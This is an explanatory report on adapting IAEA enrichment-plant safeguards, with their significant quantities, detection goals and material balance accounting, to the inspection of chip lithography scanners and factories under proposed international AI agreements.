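# Applying IAEA enrichment safeguards to chip lithography machines

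## Enrichment plants, lithography scanners and why they are compared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Through measures called safeguards, it verifies that nobody diverts declared nuclear material or misuses a declared facility. It pays close attention to uranium enrichment plants because the process that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs.

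Researchers studying international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed from this system for some years. Training a large AI model takes thousands of AI accelerators, chips built for that kind of computation. Only a few factories can make the best ones, and those factories depend on lithography scanners, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon. If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know how many accelerators the others were making. Inspecting chip factories and the scanners inside them is one way to find out.

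### What an enrichment plant does

Mined uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and enrichment raises the share to that level. Because the two isotopes behave alike chemically, enrichment plants separate them by weight. Operators warm uranium hexafluoride until it becomes a gas, then spin it in centrifuges. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235.

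One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so the operator pipes many together into a cascade, in which each stage raises the share of uranium-235 a little further. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer 2014), a set of teaching slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes the uranium's route through the plant. Feed arrives in 14-ton steel cylinders, which staff weigh and store. The gas passes through the cascade halls and leaves as enriched product, which goes into 2.5-ton cylinders, and depleted tails, which go into 14-ton cylinders.

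The difference in cylinder size makes sense once one writes down the balance. If $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails, and $x_F$, $x_P$ and $x_W$ their shares of uranium-235, then

$$F = P + W, \qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W.$$

In Boyer's model of the Iranian plant at Natanz, which he estimated from IAEA reports, 26,382 kg of uranium goes in each year. Of this, 2,552 kg comes out as product containing 3.5% uranium-235 and 23,829 kg as tails containing 0.42%, so nine-tenths of the uranium ends up as tails. About 188 kg of uranium-235 goes in, and 88 kg comes out in the product and 101 kg in the tails, which balances apart from rounding.

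The same process that enriches uranium to 5% for reactor fuel can be continued until the uranium is usable in a weapon. Safeguards practice classes uranium enriched below 20% as low enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at 20% or above as high enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons material is typically around 90%. A centrifuge plant also holds little gas at any one time, and Boyer lists how quickly it could switch from LEU to HEU among the reasons for concern. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the type of plant whether it is making reactor fuel or weapons material, and has to check what it is producing and how much.

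### What a scanner does

A chip starts as a small patch of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that will carry many copies of the same design. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The scanner repeatedly performs one kind of step.

Before a silicon wafer reaches the scanner, another machine coats it with a light-sensitive film. The scanner shines light onto a reticle, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The scanner's optics shrink the image and project it onto one patch of the wafer. The wafer then moves and the scanner exposes the next patch, until it has covered the whole wafer. Developing the film leaves openings in the shape of the pattern, and other machines etch material away through them or add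 new material. The process then repeats with a different reticle for the next layer, dozens of times for an advanced chip.

A scanner is something like a general-purpose printer. The reticles determine the product, so a factory with a working process for both phone processors and accelerators can switch between them from one day to the next on the same machine.

Scanners differ in the light they use, and the light limits how fine a pattern they can print. The usual rule of thumb is

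$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA},$$

where $R$ is half the distance from one line to the next, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and $k_1$ expresses how hard the engineers are pushing the process. For a single exposure $k_1$ cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners work at 193 nanometres through a layer of water, with an aperture of 1.35, so their lines can sit no closer than about 71 nanometres apart. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and prints much finer lines in one go.

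DUV scanners matter for AI as well as EUV scanners. *The Gaps in the New China Lithography*, by the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, considers the "5-nanometre" process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, where the tightest metal lines sit 28 nanometres apart. A DUV scanner can print a pattern four times coarser, which needs a $k_1$ of 0.391, and other machines can then turn each printed line into four. This costs more than EUV, but SemiAnalysis thought a state such as China could afford the difference. TSMC and China's SMIC had already reached the 7-nanometre generation in this way. Anyone designing an inspection system therefore has to consider that a factory can make up for a weaker scanner with extra steps on machines that are not scanners.

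The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, which cost up to nearly $400 million each, according to IAPS. SemiAnalysis names ASML and the Japanese firm Nikon as makers of DUV scanners of the class just described. China alone has several hundred DUV machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute. An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus. A centrifuge is one to three metres tall and half a metre across, by Boyer's figures, and his model of Natanz has 8,856 of them. A chip factory therefore has far fewer machines to watch than an enrichment plant, but each is far more valuable and can make a much wider range of products.

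### Why people put the two side by side

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA focuses on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step toward a bomb, while designing and assembling the device is comparatively simple. If inspectors can account for the material, the rest of a weapons programme can achieve little.

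AI chip production looks like a similar choke point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run. Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants to halt the race to more powerful AI. *The Chip Making Machine at the Center of Chinese Dual Use Concerns*, from Georgetown University's CSET, places the choke points for chipmaking equipment in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

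Governments have so far responded with export controls. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wants the United States and its allies to stop maintaining certain DUV scanners already in China, in addition to blocking sales. Export controls are meant to keep a machine out of a country, whereas safeguards apply to a machine that is already running there, in a state that has agreed to inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the IAEA works with the consent of states and cannot enforce anything on its own.

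Scanners are also easier to inspect than AI models. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects to the idea of an IAEA for AI because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while the capabilities of an AI system offer nothing comparable. The objection has force against inspecting models but much less against inspecting scanners, which are the size of a bus and have serial numbers. Proposals that start from hardware therefore avoid part of the objection, though it may still apply to what the scanners produce.

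However, the bottleneck is wider than ASML's monopoly on EUV suggests. In April 2026, Fedasiuk and Torres expected China's DUV fleet to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies (individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) that year, which Huawei would package into accelerators. This is a forecast of capacity, and working accelerators also need memory and packaging. Still, it fits the SemiAnalysis calculation. An inspection regime that covered only EUV scanners would miss those dies, so any useful counterpart to the centrifuge has to include the better DUV machines.

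### Nuclear-style verification for AI hardware

Baker's study is mostly a history of how the IAEA and the superpowers verified nuclear agreements, using methods that ranged from sealed containers and cameras to inspectors posted at the gates of missile factories. He then considers whether AI agreements would be harder to verify, and concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be ones that nuclear arms control had already managed. The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures. Weaker earlier systems did fail, and Iraq came close to a weapon in the early 1990s through facilities it had never declared. Baker also expects states to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI is a lesser security concern for them. The AI rules he considers apply to training and would be verified through mechanisms built onto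 the chips.

Scher and Thiergart prefer following chips from the factory onward to searching for hidden data centres, and they think meeting the goal would require the world to treat AI chips about as seriously as nuclear materials. They acknowledge one weakness in the comparison, which is that a lost chip is hard to find again because it looks like any other computer part from a distance. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, which Baker lists among the reasons they are unusually easy to track. If chips give off no such signal, tracking them has to rely more on the record of where they came from, which begins at the factory.

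For the factory, they describe using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to confirm that a plant has its declared capacity and makes or ships nothing unauthorised. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. They give tracking the inputs to chip production, including EUV scanners, a medium feasibility rating and a timeline of one to three years, and leave the details to later work.

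The 2025 agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues puts this into treaty language. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs, and a technical body would oversee compliance. Article VI would require monitoring of chip production from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are in a declared data centre. Production of AI chips would stop where monitoring is not feasible. The coalition may also cap how many chips the world makes in a year, so that no state can build up the capacity to leave the agreement quickly.

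Article VI is stricter about machines than about chips. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval, while sales of manufacturing equipment, which the treaty defines to include lithography, need the consent of every state on the coalition's Executive Council. Equipment is treated more strictly because a factory can go on producing accelerators for many years after its owner has left the agreement, whereas the accelerators themselves go out of date in a few years. As precedent, the drafters cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, which restricts trade in equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce fissile material. That phrase describes a centrifuge cascade well but not a scanner, because nobody designs scanners especially for AI chips. The draft therefore defines the equipment by its use, so the rule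 could cover one of two identical scanners and not the other, depending on what their owners print.

The draft leaves monitoring methods to an annex, so it does not settle what an inspector would do beside a scanner. The commentary is also inconsistent about how hard monitoring would be. In one place the drafters call chip production more complicated to monitor than missile production, because a chip's appearance reveals little about its function. A page later they say AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. These claims can both be true of a finished product, if the inspector has its specification or can open it up. But the memory consists of separate chips, which are joined to the logic die only at packaging. An inspector at the scanner could not yet use the memory to identify an AI chip and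 would have to rely on the circuit pattern itself.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for counterparts in AI development and computing hardware to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She develops three in detail, including the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of the type, quantity, form and exact location of all nuclear material at a site. Her counterpart is a confidential hardware inventory for data centres, covering chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling. A similar list of the scanners and reticles in a chip factory would be a natural extension.

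Krawec rates the feasibility of her inventory as low, while Scher and Thiergart rate that of a registry of chips and their locations as "high, under one year". Krawec is judging what could happen now, when no body has the power to demand such a list. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and judge whether the technique would then work. They make the same assumption when they assess factory inspections, so their optimism there is little guide to whether a government would open its factories.

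None of this is a part-by-part comparison of an enrichment plant with a chip factory. The closest comparison in the literature likens chips to nuclear material. Brundage does this too in *Iran and the Opportunities and Limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, where he imagines an agency that knows where the biggest data centres are, much as the IAEA tracks enriched uranium. In the table, "inferred" marks a pairing based on how the two technologies work rather than on a cited proposal.

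| Enrichment plant | Chip factory | Reason to pair them | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Scanner | Scarce machine without which there is no product | Inferred; Scher and colleagues use nuclear trade rules as precedent for controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Cascade | Whole production line | Single machines achieve little until the operator combines them | Inferred |
| Uranium in process | Wafer | Passes through the machines and changes on the way | Inferred |
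| Enriched uranium | Finished accelerator | Gives its owner the capability that states may want to limit | Scher and Thiergart; Brundage |
| Enrichment level | Chip design, fixed by the reticles | Separates an ordinary product from a restricted one | Inferred |

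## What would count as a violation, and how large

No inspector can check every gram of uranium in a plant or every wafer in a chip factory. A safeguards system therefore needs a stated goal: how much has to go missing before it matters, and how soon somebody has to notice. For enrichment plants, Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, give two main figures. Inspectors should detect

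- the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in LEU, natural uranium or depleted uranium within one year, and
- the production and diversion of 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU within one month.

They should also detect misuse of the plant, such as feeding in undeclared uranium or rearranging the cascades.

Both figures count only the uranium-235. In reactor fuel enriched to 5%, 75 kg of it is contained in 1.5 tonnes of uranium. In Boyer's model of Natanz, a year's product contains 88 kg of uranium-235, so the 75 kg goal is most of a year's production. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, consider a commercial plant that makes roughly 45 tonnes of 5% uranium a month, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. Its product contains about 75 kg of uranium-235 a day, so it produces the goal quantity daily.

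### Where the nuclear figures come from

The IAEA calls these two masses significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. It includes the material that a state would unavoidably lose while processing the metal and shaping the parts, so it is larger than the critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction. For plutonium the figure is 8 kg. Experts advising the agency recommended these values in the 1970s for the case of a state without nuclear weapons acquiring its first one. The figures for weapon-usable material go back to a 1967 United Nations report.

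The LEU figure is higher because the state would still have to enrich the material, and some uranium-235 would end up in the tails. How much higher it should be depends on how enriched the material already is. In an idealised calculation, Goldston and colleagues find that 8 tonnes of natural uranium are enough for one significant quantity of weapons-grade HEU, which fits the IAEA's equivalent of 10 tonnes fairly well. With uranium already enriched to 5%, 0.6 tonnes would be enough. That amount contains only 30 kg of uranium-235, so a state that took slightly less than 75 kg of uranium-235 in this form might have enough for two weapons.

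The figures for weapon-usable material also have critics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to describing a significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* covers a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the quantities about eightfold, on the grounds that a weapon that compresses its core needs much less material. If the critics are right, a state could take enough material for a weapon even if inspectors fully met their goal.

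The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised on substitute materials and tested the rest of the device. Conversion then takes 7–10 days for HEU metal, one to three weeks for pure HEU compounds, and 3–12 months for uranium below 20%, which must be enriched further. Detection should take about as long as conversion, which is roughly why the deadline is one month for HEU and one year for uranium below 20%. The IAEA now tailors its approach to each state, and may accept a longer detection time where it has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

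An inspection goal has a quantity part and a timeliness part. To meet the quantity part, inspectors do enough work to conclude that nobody has taken a significant quantity over the accounting period, usually a year, even in many small portions. To meet the timeliness part, they visit often enough to notice if somebody takes it all at once. Heinonen (2017), a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, writes that in practice the agency gives more weight to the quantity part. This matters for enrichment plants because at a large plant the timeliness part is the harder one to meet.

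Goldston and colleagues estimate that if the operator of the large plant described above turned part of it to weapons production, the plant could make 17 significant quantities of weapons-usable uranium in a month. They stress that such estimates give only a qualitative sense of the problem, and the operator would first need time to convert the plant. Even so, that rate is hard to reconcile with a one-month deadline for detection. An inspector who raised the alarm on day 30 would have met the goal, but the state would already have material for 17 weapons. The deadline is based on how long it takes to turn one batch of HEU into a bomb and doesn't account for the batches the plant makes in the meantime.

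Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a diversion of the stated size if one has happened. The IAEA sets a target for it for a given quantity and period, and the target can be well below 100%. One example in the IAEA safeguards glossary is an inspection of fresh reactor fuel with a 50% chance of finding gross defects. A 50% chance may be enough to deter a state that has a lot to lose, especially if the inspectors come back. The advisers also set a goal for false alarms, because inspectors can always catch more diversions if they are willing to wrongly accuse more operators.

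### Choosing an equivalent for chips

A comparable goal for chips has to start from what the states have agreed to prevent. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, that is a large training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. States would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and any further training of an existing model that uses more than $10^{23}$ FLOP. Smaller training runs, down to $10^{22}$ FLOP, would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues describe these thresholds as best guesses that need more study.

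They measure hardware in H100s, Nvidia accelerators that each perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. By their calculation, 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed take 7.3 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. The threshold is therefore based on how long the owner of that much hardware would need to do something forbidden with it, which is similar to the reasoning behind the IAEA's goals.

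An undeclared cluster is the most direct candidate for a chip equivalent of the significant quantity, because its owner has everything needed to break the agreement. At the same settings, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about 28 hours. But the cluster is also the furthest from the factory, and inspectors would have to find it first. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well they could do this with satellites, electricity records and similar methods. It concludes that clusters are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts, provided nobody is trying to hide them. Below that size, they look more and more like ordinary buildings. With active concealment, the paper cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 10,000 figure for unconcealed clusters rests on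 a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

An undeclared batch of accelerators is therefore the more useful candidate violation for a factory. If inspectors cannot count on finding a cluster of 10,000 accelerators once it is running, they need a good chance of noticing when that many leave the production line unrecorded. The batch is also more like nuclear material, since the plant makes it and somebody can carry it away.

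Whether 10,000 is the right number depends on which training runs the states want to prevent. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with a strict limit on training. Scher and colleagues set the limit at $10^{24}$, another proposal sets it at $10^{25}$, and two set it at $10^{27}$. A cluster that reaches the lowest limit in 28 hours would need more than three years to reach the highest, so 10,000 accelerators might be an emergency under one agreement and a minor matter under another. These proposals differ by a factor of a thousand, whereas critics of the IAEA's significant quantity disagree with it by a factor of two or perhaps eight.

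### From accelerators to scanner-hours

An inspector in a factory sees wafers and machine time rather than accelerators, so the goal needs converting. Suppose that each accelerator contains two large logic dies, that 62 such dies fit on a wafer, and that 70% of them work. Suppose also that the design has 20 layers printed with EUV light and that a scanner exposes 200 wafers an hour. Then 10,000 accelerators need

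$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 2}{62 \times 0.70} \approx 461 \text{ wafers}, \qquad \frac{461 \times 20}{200} \approx 46 \text{ scanner-hours}.$$

These inputs are round assumptions, not a manufacturer's figures, but simple geometry offers a check on the number of dies. A common approximation for a wafer of diameter $d$ and dies of area $S$ is

$$N \approx \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}},$$

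where the second term allows for incomplete dies at the edge. With a 300 mm wafer and dies of 830 square millimetres, this gives 62. A scanner's exposure field is normally 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, so dies of that size are near the largest that one exposure can print.

The other inputs could be further off. If only half the dies worked, the scanner processed 100 wafers an hour and the design had 25 EUV layers, the batch would take 645 wafers and 161 scanner-hours, still less than a week on one machine. The H100 has a single large die, so two-die accelerators of similar quality would count for about two H100s each, and 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only half the wafers. A factory relying on DUV scanners would need more exposures for the finest layers. This estimate also leaves out the coarser layers that an EUV factory prints on its DUV machines. With any of these changes,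 the batch would still take days rather than months.

The batch's 46 hours would appear in the factory's logs as 20 separate visits to a scanner, one for each EUV layer, rather than as one suspicious block. Each visit would last a little over two hours. Over three months of continuous running, the total is about 2% of one scanner's time.

Exposure is also a small part of the time it takes to make a usable cluster. As a rough assumption, processing the wafers takes three months, packaging and testing the accelerators takes one month, and installing them takes another. The owner could then start training about five months after the first EUV exposure. This delay corresponds to conversion time for nuclear material, and it shrinks as the hardware gets closer to installation. The table compares these assumed times with the IAEA's conversion times, using inferred pairings.

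| What the state has hidden | Time until it could finish a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP | Nearest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers at the first EUV exposure | About five months | Uranium below 20%: 3–12 months |
| Finished accelerators, not yet installed | About one month | Pure HEU compounds: 1–3 weeks |
| A working cluster of 10,000 accelerators | About a day, or less | HEU metal: 7–10 days |

Chips compare fairly well at the factory, where an inspector who checks the scanner records every month or two would have time to raise an alarm before anyone could use the accelerators. But a clandestine cluster that is already running leaves almost no time. If the negotiators followed the IAEA's practice of assuming that the state has prepared everything else in advance, they would also have to assume that it has an empty data centre with power connected, which might cut the installation time from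 a month to a week or two.

The remaining candidate is a missing scanner, for which the natural threshold is one. Losing one would be serious. With the inputs above, a scanner can expose enough wafers for about 217 accelerators an hour, or 1.9 million a year if it never stopped and the rest of the line kept up. However, its owner would need a hidden factory to use it, and Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert factories cannot produce frontier AI chips today because they would have to be too large and complex. The deadline for noticing a missing scanner could therefore be fairly relaxed.

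But a goal of detecting missing scanners would not, by itself, catch the 46-hour case. The operator could print 10,000 undeclared accelerators and every machine would still be in place with the right serial number. A factory also needs a goal stated in accelerators or wafers, just as the IAEA has separate goals for LEU and HEU at the same plant.

### Why the batch cannot be very small

A batch size of 16 H100-equivalents would match the limit on clusters but is probably too small. Sixteen two-die accelerators would take less than one wafer and about four and a half minutes of scanner time, and a factory could lose that much to an ordinary processing fault. The draft agreement's requirement to track every new AI chip is even stricter. It makes sense as a rule for the factory owner, but it is a very demanding inspection goal because somebody still has to check that the records are true.

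Suppose a data centre declares $N$ accelerators, the owner has replaced $d$ of them with dummies, and an inspector tests $n$ chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one dummy is approximately

$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^d.$$

At a site with 100,000 accelerators, an inspector who wants a 95% chance of detecting a loss has to test about 30 accelerators if 10,000 are missing, about 17,000 if 16 are missing, and 95,000 if one is missing. Better records and electronic identification could make each test less work, but detecting very small losses would still take a huge number of tests. This is why the IAEA ties its effort to a quantity that matters instead of trying to catch every loss.

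Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about small quantities. They argue that chip tracking does not break down at any particular cluster size, because the authorities follow each chip individually from the factory. They concede that stealing enough chips in transit is easier when fewer are needed. Their argument holds as long as the records are complete. Random checks are meant for cases where the records are false, and in those cases the size of the batch matters a great deal.

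### A threshold that moves

The significant quantity has been stable. Moore quotes an account tracing the 25 kg and 75 kg figures to the IAEA's first safeguards glossary in 1980, and the 2022 edition has the same values. As the critics point out, a skilled designer can make a weapon with less material, but the properties of uranium-235 set a minimum, and 25 kg of it is as dangerous now as it was in 1980.

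No comparable floor is in sight for chips. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued for three years, about 370 accelerators could do the work of today's 10,000. In the conversion above, 461 wafers would become 17, and 46 scanner-hours would become less than two. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below a single H100 to offer the same protection. The yearly rate is an average, and some savings come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the model design behind current language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving on its own.

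Better chips cause another kind of drift. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for part of it, because an accelerator twice as fast counts double. A goal stated in wafers or scanner-hours has no such correction. If new dies do twice as much work, the same capability needs half the wafers, so inspectors have to redo the conversion for every important new design. Koopmanschap and Barten add that training over slower connections makes it easier to spread a cluster over several small sites.

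Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient AI methods to slow the drift. If the ban worked, the thresholds could last much longer. But the goal at the factory would then depend on whether states can verify what researchers are doing, which is a much less physical question than whether 461 wafers are missing. The 25 kg figure used in nuclear inspections stays useful without a ban on physics research.

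The draft allows the parties to revise the thresholds. Where delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the FLOP limits or the permitted cluster size immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Any member could veto it, so either of the initial members, the United States and China, could restore the old limit after a month. On paper, this is much faster than anything the IAEA has done with the significant quantity.

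The IAEA's experience suggests why states might still hesitate. Moore estimates that halving the significant quantity for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often. He adds that the agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political dispute among its members. A chip regime that tried to keep up with a threefold annual improvement would face that dispute every year. The extra work would be manageable at first. In the example of the 100,000 accelerators, the inspector's sample would grow from about 30 to 90 after one year and to roughly 800 after three. The workload would become very heavy as the threshold approached a few dozen chips.

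Lowering a threshold also changes the status of hardware that people already own. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later limit for clusters. Somebody who had legally kept 12 in an office would have to declare them, and the authorities would have to find the owners who did not. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

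The same problem affects old gaps in the records. If inspectors let 1,000 missing accelerators pass because the goal was 10,000, they may find three years later that 1,000 is well above the new goal. The accelerators could be anywhere by then. Some will have failed or become too slow to be worth running, whereas uranium stays usable, so chips are easier to safeguard in this respect. But better algorithms run on old accelerators too, so the authorities could not write off the missing ones because of their age alone.

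## Material accountancy and the missing conserved quantity

Inspectors start with the operator's accounting records to find out whether 75 kg of uranium-235 has gone missing from an enrichment plant. Material accountancy means measuring the material that enters, leaves and remains in a defined area, and testing whether the figures balance. The operator takes the measurements and keeps the records, and the IAEA checks both.

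### From the cylinder to the yearly inventory

The plant first has to be divided into material balance areas. An area qualifies if the operator can determine how much nuclear material crosses its boundary and how much is inside. IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* suggests separate areas for receiving and shipping, for the process itself, for weighing and analysis, and for waste. Separate areas make errors easier to trace, because a mistake in receiving or shipping is not confused with a problem in the cascades. In each area the operator measures uranium at agreed key measurement points, such as the scale where cylinders arrive. A state can also ask for a special area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors can measure what goes in and comes out without seeing what happens inside.

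A feed cylinder arrives with the sender's figures for its contents. The operator weighs the cylinder and compares the result with the sender's figure. The scale is normally accurate to about 0.01% of the total weight, according to Durst and colleagues. To calculate how much uranium-235 is inside, the operator also needs the purity and enrichment of the uranium.

Inspectors pick some of the cylinders at random and repeat the measurements. They may use the operator's scale after testing it with certified weights that the IAEA keeps under seal. They measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound, then use a gamma-ray detector to determine the enrichment from outside the cylinder. Laboratory analysis of a uranium sample is more accurate but slow and intrusive, so the IAEA combines a few such analyses with many quick measurements. The quick measurements are enough to detect an empty cylinder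 substituted for a full one, but laboratory analysis is needed to detect a small amount taken from each of many cylinders.

These checks work only if the operator can't rewrite the records after learning which cylinder the inspector has chosen. One solution is an electronic mailbox, where the operator enters each change soon after it happens and cannot take the entry back. The deadline might be, for example, a day after filling or disconnecting a cylinder. The cylinder then stays in a set place for a set time in case inspectors want to see it. Inspectors come either on a monthly schedule or at short notice. Durst and colleagues put the number of short-notice visits at three to six a year. The IAEA wants every receipt and shipment to be available for checking, and aims to check at least 20% of the flow.

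Once a year the operator takes a full physical inventory and the IAEA verifies it. At a large plant, verification can take ten inspectors five working days. The plant keeps running during this time because stopping the centrifuges would be uneconomic. Staff may replace the cylinders connected to the process with ones that inspectors have already verified, so that inspectors can check the cylinders that were removed.

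### Closing the balance

The yearly inventory allows the operator to calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening inventory} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing inventory}.$$

The first three terms give the amount that should be in the area according to the books, and the last is the amount the operator found. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain.

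The operator does this calculation for total uranium and again for uranium-235. Suppose somebody took a tonne of uranium enriched to 4.5% and left a tonne of natural uranium in its place. Total uranium would still balance, but the uranium-235 would be about 38 kg short.

As an example, take a plant that processes 1,000 tonnes of natural uranium in a year, makes product at 4.5% and leaves tails at 0.25%. If nothing is lost and the inventory is the same at both ends of the year, the two balance equations given earlier fix the amount of product:

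$$P = F\,\frac{x_F - x_W}{x_P - x_W} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{0.711 - 0.25}{4.5 - 0.25} \approx 108.5 \text{ tonnes}.$$

| | Uranium (tonnes) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 | 0.711% | 7.11 |
| Product | 108.5 | 4.5% | 4.88 |
| Tails | 891.5 | 0.25% | 2.23 |
| Feed minus product and tails | 0 | | 0 |

Real measurements never balance this neatly. The IAEA glossary gives an expected uncertainty (a relative standard deviation, $\delta$) of 0.2% for closing the balance at an enrichment plant, a value that dates from operating experience in the 1970s. For the 7.11 tonnes of uranium-235 in the feed, that is about 14 kg. A MUF of 10 or 15 kg in either direction would therefore be unremarkable in a year when nobody took any material.

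### How large a loss would show

Inspectors have to choose how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. If they set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 23 kg in this example, measurement error will set it off in 5% of years. A real loss must then be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to have a 95% chance of setting it off. The smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect is therefore

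$$L = 3.29\,\delta A,$$

where $A$ is the throughput between inventories. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, explains that the IAEA once used this formula to set itself a more realistic target at plants where it could not meet its detection goal. In the example $L$ is 47 kg, comfortably below the 75 kg goal.

But $L$ grows with the size of the plant, while the goal stays at 75 kg. $L$ reaches 75 kg when the yearly feed is about 1,600 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 11.4 tonnes of uranium-235. For larger plants, the yearly balance cannot meet the goal on its own. With a false alarm rate of 1%, which the glossary gives as a typical value, the limit would fall to about 1,300 tonnes.

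The next table applies the same 0.2% to three plants. The large one is the commercial plant that Goldston and colleagues considered, which makes 45 tonnes of 5% product a month. If its tails also contain 0.25%, it needs about 5,600 tonnes of feed a year.

| Plant | Uranium-235 in yearly feed | Standard deviation of MUF | Smallest loss with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer's model of Natanz | 188 kg | 0.4 kg | 1.2 kg |
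| The 1,000-tonne example | 7.1 tonnes | 14 kg | 47 kg |
| Large commercial plant | 39.6 tonnes | 79 kg | 260 kg |

At the large plant, measurement error would produce an apparent loss of 75 kg or more about one year in six. If someone took 75 kg, the alarm would go off only about a quarter of the time.

The IAEA expects the operator's precision scales to improve accuracy significantly, provided that it can authenticate their readings. But weighing is probably not the main source of error, because a constant scale error of 0.01% would change the measured amount of uranium-235 in the 1,000-tonne example by less than 1 kg. Even if the overall uncertainty fell by half, the yearly balance would suffice only up to about 3,200 tonnes of feed.

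Inspectors can also close the balance more often. At the large plant, a month's feed contains about 3.3 tonnes of uranium-235, so the detectable loss in a single month falls to 22 kg. An operator who took 6 kg every month would stay well below that, so inspectors also add up the MUF over many periods. If each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a total loss of 75 kg over the year is just about detectable. If a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, the errors accumulate, and adding up monthly balances detects no smaller a yearly loss than a single annual balance would.

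Cleary, Carchon and van der Meer (2009), in *Safeguard Analysis of Material Flows in a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*, replaced frequent balances with a continuous one by simulating a system that constantly compares the mass entering and leaving a plant. The system detected both diversion scenarios they tried, but they had not tested it in a real plant.

When the MUF or its running total approaches 75 kg, the IAEA may ask to remeasure cylinders and to look for uranium in the cascade halls, traps and waste. Durst and colleagues write that if the figure stays at or above 75 kg, the agency may declare an anomaly and take the matter to its Board of Governors.

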